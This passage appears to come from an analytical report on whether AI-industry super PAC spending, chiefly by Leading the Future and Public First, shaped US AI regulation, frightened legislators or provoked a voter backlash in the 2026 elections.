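AI super PACs can't explain most of the federal gridlock on AI, because the gridlock began before they formed. Leading the Future did not exist when Schumer's roadmap stalled in 2024 or when the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025. The group also wants Congress to pass a national standard that overrides state laws, and Congress has not done so despite the group's $37.6 million.

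Leading the Future is better off if Congress does nothing than if it passes strict rules. Rogelberg argues that a slow Congress favors Leading the Future's side, while different laws in each state favor Anthropic and Public First. Under that arrangement, each network gets part of what it wants, though not because of its campaign spending.

The evidence that lobbying weakened AI regulation is stronger than the evidence that campaign money did. Companies were lobbying long before 2025, and New York's governor weakened the RAISE Act in private after technology interests had fought it. Nvidia opposed the GAIN AI Act before negotiators dropped it. Both cases suggest that lobbying had an effect, but the governor and the president may have wanted those outcomes anyway. Lobbying spending totals add little evidence because they don't show which meetings changed a bill.

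### Whether it frightens legislators who are never attacked

A super PAC can attack one supporter of regulation to scare the others. Kovacevich described both networks' spending as partly "a signal to other politicians". Leading the Future's spending fits that description, because nearly all of the $8.2 million it spent against candidates went to opposing Bores.

This effect would be hard to detect even if it were large, because a legislator who decides not to sponsor a bill leaves no vote or filing behind. Researchers could compare similar legislators with and without upcoming primaries, or track who dropped AI bills after the attacks on Bores began, but no such study seems to exist.

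The available signs suggest any fear among state legislators is limited. They introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. The White House had helped stop an AI bill by Doug Fiefia of Utah. He criticized AI super PACs during his campaign for the state Senate and won his race in June. But Fiefia may be unusually stubborn, and a count of bills can't show whether sponsors made them milder to avoid trouble.

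Losses in November should also make the threat of campaign spending less frightening. White argues that much of crypto's power in Congress comes from members' fear of its money, and that Brown's victory gives them less to fear. The same is probably true of AI groups, though Leading the Future still has more than $20 million, according to Stan, and can spend it in the 2028 primaries, where the same sum has more effect.

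### Whether it provokes a backlash

Andrews, Lasher and Fiefia all campaigned against AI money. That money may also have helped supporters of AI safeguards raise funds. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the group's organizers attributed its fundraising to anger at spending by pro-industry super PACs. The organizers have an interest in saying so, and the group doesn't publish a donor list that could confirm it.

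Sledge's sources think the backlash also changed the industry's tactics, and that Leading the Future held back in the general election because its backers realized how unpopular AI had become. The timing fits, but the group may have had more ordinary reasons. Candidates who are almost sure to win are cheap to support, and a network that wants allies in both parties has good reason to avoid the races that decide which party controls Congress.

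There is much less evidence that voters punished candidates for accepting the industry's help. *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's candidate lost in Texas and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races, so big spenders of several kinds did badly that year. Democrats also won Senate races in Kansas, where AI groups spent only $81,000, and in Texas, where White lists no AI money, so they evidently didn't need a backlash against AI money to win in Republican states.

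South Carolina is the best place to look for an effect on voters, because Leading the Future spent the most there and Andrews made the spending a campaign issue. If Graham ran well behind other Republicans on the same ballot in the places that saw the most ads, the money may have hurt Graham. Graham's loss alone doesn't show this, because nine of the ten Republicans in the table lost that year.
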